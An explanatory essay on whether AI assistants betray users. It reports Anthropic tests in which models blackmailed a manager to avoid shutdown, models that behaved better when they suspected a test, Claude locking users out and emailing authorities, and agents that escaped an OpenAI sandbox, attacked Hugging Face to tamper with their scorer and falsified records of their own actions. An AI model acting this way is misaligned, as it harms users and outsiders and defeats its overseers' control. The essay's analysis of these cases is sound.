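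The outsiders who benefit are sometimes dissidents. NDTV's *A Secret Chinese Campaign Was Exposed By 1 Mistake* reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to keep a running record of a covert campaign against the government's critics abroad. OpenAI banned the account and published what it had learned. Like the woman in Florida, the official had relied on the product, and he or she had at least as much reason to feel exposed.

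Police can also obtain conversations without the company's involvement. A 19-year-old student in Missouri asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail for smashing car windscreens. Police found the conversation when they searched his phone with his consent, according to The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT*. Altman had already warned that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer, and that a court could order OpenAI to hand them over. He said he thought this should change.

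Business Today also mentions contractors who check the accuracy of results from the image editor in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and who can see users' prompts and uploaded photographs. Improving a product is a harder reason to defend than preventing a shooting, because no third party is in danger and the only interest to weigh against the user's privacy is Microsoft's interest in a better editor.

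### Shared chats and advertisements

In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches, some of them about people's health or marriages. The users had created links to share the chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them, but many apparently did not understand what the box did. OpenAI removed the option soon after the press reported this. This looks more like careless design than disloyalty, since OpenAI had little to gain from publishing its users' private conversations.

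Advertising is closer to the case of the hotel assistant. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommended. Unlike the traveller in the hotel example, who knew nothing about the commission, a ChatGPT user can see the advertisement. But she can't easily check the promise about the answers, because she would need to know what ChatGPT would have said if nobody had been paying.

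In February 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ran television advertisements with titles such as "Betrayal". In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and an adviser representing a chatbot steers him towards a dating site. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of advertising it depicted. Anthropic was promoting its own product as the loyal one, so the campaign is evidence of what its marketers thought would worry people rather than of what ChatGPT does.

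### Models that blackmailed a manager

No user in these disputes had shown that a model was working for itself. Researchers have tried to produce that behaviour in the laboratory.

The blackmail in Anthropic's May 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 came from one model in one scenario. In June 2025 Anthropic published a broader study of what it called "agentic misalignment" that tested 16 models from several developers in invented companies, with access to staff email. In the best-known version, a model pursuing a goal for the company came across messages showing that a manager would soon shut it down, that his plans for the company conflicted with its goal, and that he was having an affair.

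Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the manager in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could be enough on its own to lead to blackmail. Instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

In the scenario, the model failed its operator, the company that had given it access to the email, and the manager might well say it had betrayed him. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It also acknowledged that the scenarios left the models few other options and put the useful secret directly in front of them, which seldom happens in real offices.

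Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against another possible explanation for the blackmail, that the models were acting out a story they recognised as fiction. If Claude had been doing that, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being tested. The result supports the suspicion that models behave well only when watched, and it means that good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak reassurance. But what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

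Newer models do better on these tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. It also reported that the model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and that it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognizing the tests. All tests of this kind are less reliable when a system can recognize them and hide how it would otherwise behave.

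### An assistant that reports its user

The document that described the blackmail also reported an almost opposite result. When testers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a computer, told it to act boldly or take initiative, and let it discover serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking them out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it found a drug company falsifying clinical trial results and wrote to the regulators.

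Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described this online in May 2025, and many readers concluded that Claude would spy on them. He deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests that gave Claude unusual freedom and very unusual instructions, not in normal use. In SnitchBench, a test that software developer Theo Browne built around a similar medical fraud, models from several companies also wrote to the authorities when their instructions encouraged them to act boldly.

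A model that reports fraud is disloyal to its user but helps the patients who would have taken the drug. Similarly, when Stout's getaway driver goes to the police, the gang's sense of betrayal gives nobody else a reason to wish she had kept quiet. But a model that sees only a few files and can't make enquiries may be wrong, and it could ruin an innocent researcher over a mislabelled spreadsheet. In the Florida case, a person at least decided whether to call the police.

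Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* describes a recent Reddit claim that ChatGPT found FBI addresses, wrote a message and sent it from a user's Gmail account without asking. The newspaper couldn't verify the claim, and the original post has disappeared. The surviving evidence includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT apparently admits that it "crossed a serious line". Even if genuine, the screenshot proves little, because chatbots readily apologise for things they have not done. Some commenters called the story fake on the ground that ChatGPT can only chat, which is a poor reason because assistants with access to email do exist.

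### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test and attacked a real company. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software, and had reduced their usual safeguards. It had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers. Starting on 11 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems.

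METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

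ExploitGym included some tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, and agents stuck on one of these looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they organised a search for ways to deceive or tamper with it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

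OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The tasks were meant to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, and on impossible tasks they could not get one by showing skill. The coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the same kind of mismatch on a small scale.

#### Whom the agents failed

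The agents failed their operator, OpenAI, by breaking the limits it had set. Hugging Face and the owners of the other systems that agents entered that summer were outsiders. An outsider can be the victim of an AI without having trusted it.

Two of METR's findings suggest that the agents did more than break a limit, which need not be a betrayal in itself. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Their reasoning also shows that many knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent refused and described what another was doing as malicious, according to the version of the report posted online as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The others could therefore have reached the same conclusion.

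Some agents also took part in experiments that risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Stout ties betrayal to taking another side, and the group was something like another side. But the agents had nearly identical problems, so helping the group was a sensible way to solve them, and that kind of cooperation does not require comradeship.

#### Is it better than hatred?

The agents in METR's main findings were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face was in the way or had something useful. Pursuing a task beyond its limits explains their conduct much better than hatred of people does. Nothing in those findings resembles the hostility of the machines in *The Terminator*.

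That distinction matters in practice. A developer can remove impossible tasks, check its scoring, and train agents to give up and report a fault. Each of these measures should help with agents that are too determined to succeed, but none would do much about an agent that wished people harm.

That is little comfort to those affected, though, since Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whatever its motive. Bostrom argued that AI could be dangerous without hating people, because people can be an obstacle or a resource for almost any goal. On that view, an agent that breaks into another company's systems for a test score is more worrying than a malicious one. Malice would be a fault in a particular model, but every agent has a task, and companies train agents to be persistent because customers want work finished.

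### How often this happens

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A reader of the online version objected to the terms and wanted investigators as independent as those who study plane crashes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters OpenAI had still not disclosed.

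Even a perfect account of one week in July would not show how often agents overstep. Those that joined the attack were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but most of the others may never have found the message board. OpenAI had also asked the agents to break into software and had relaxed their safeguards, just as Anthropic's testers had written the affair and the threat of shutdown into their test. It remains unknown how often an assistant with an ordinary job, such as booking travel, would act against its user without such encouragement.

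Neither company records nor user complaints reliably measure how often AI systems betray users. Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from police in the second half of 2025, but it leaves out cases in which Anthropic approached the police itself. Complaints would also miss a commission that an assistant successfully hid, because users wouldn't know about it.

METR says outsiders would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models again in similar situations to investigate such incidents better, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could also search a model's training records for earlier incidents of the same kind, and remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away.
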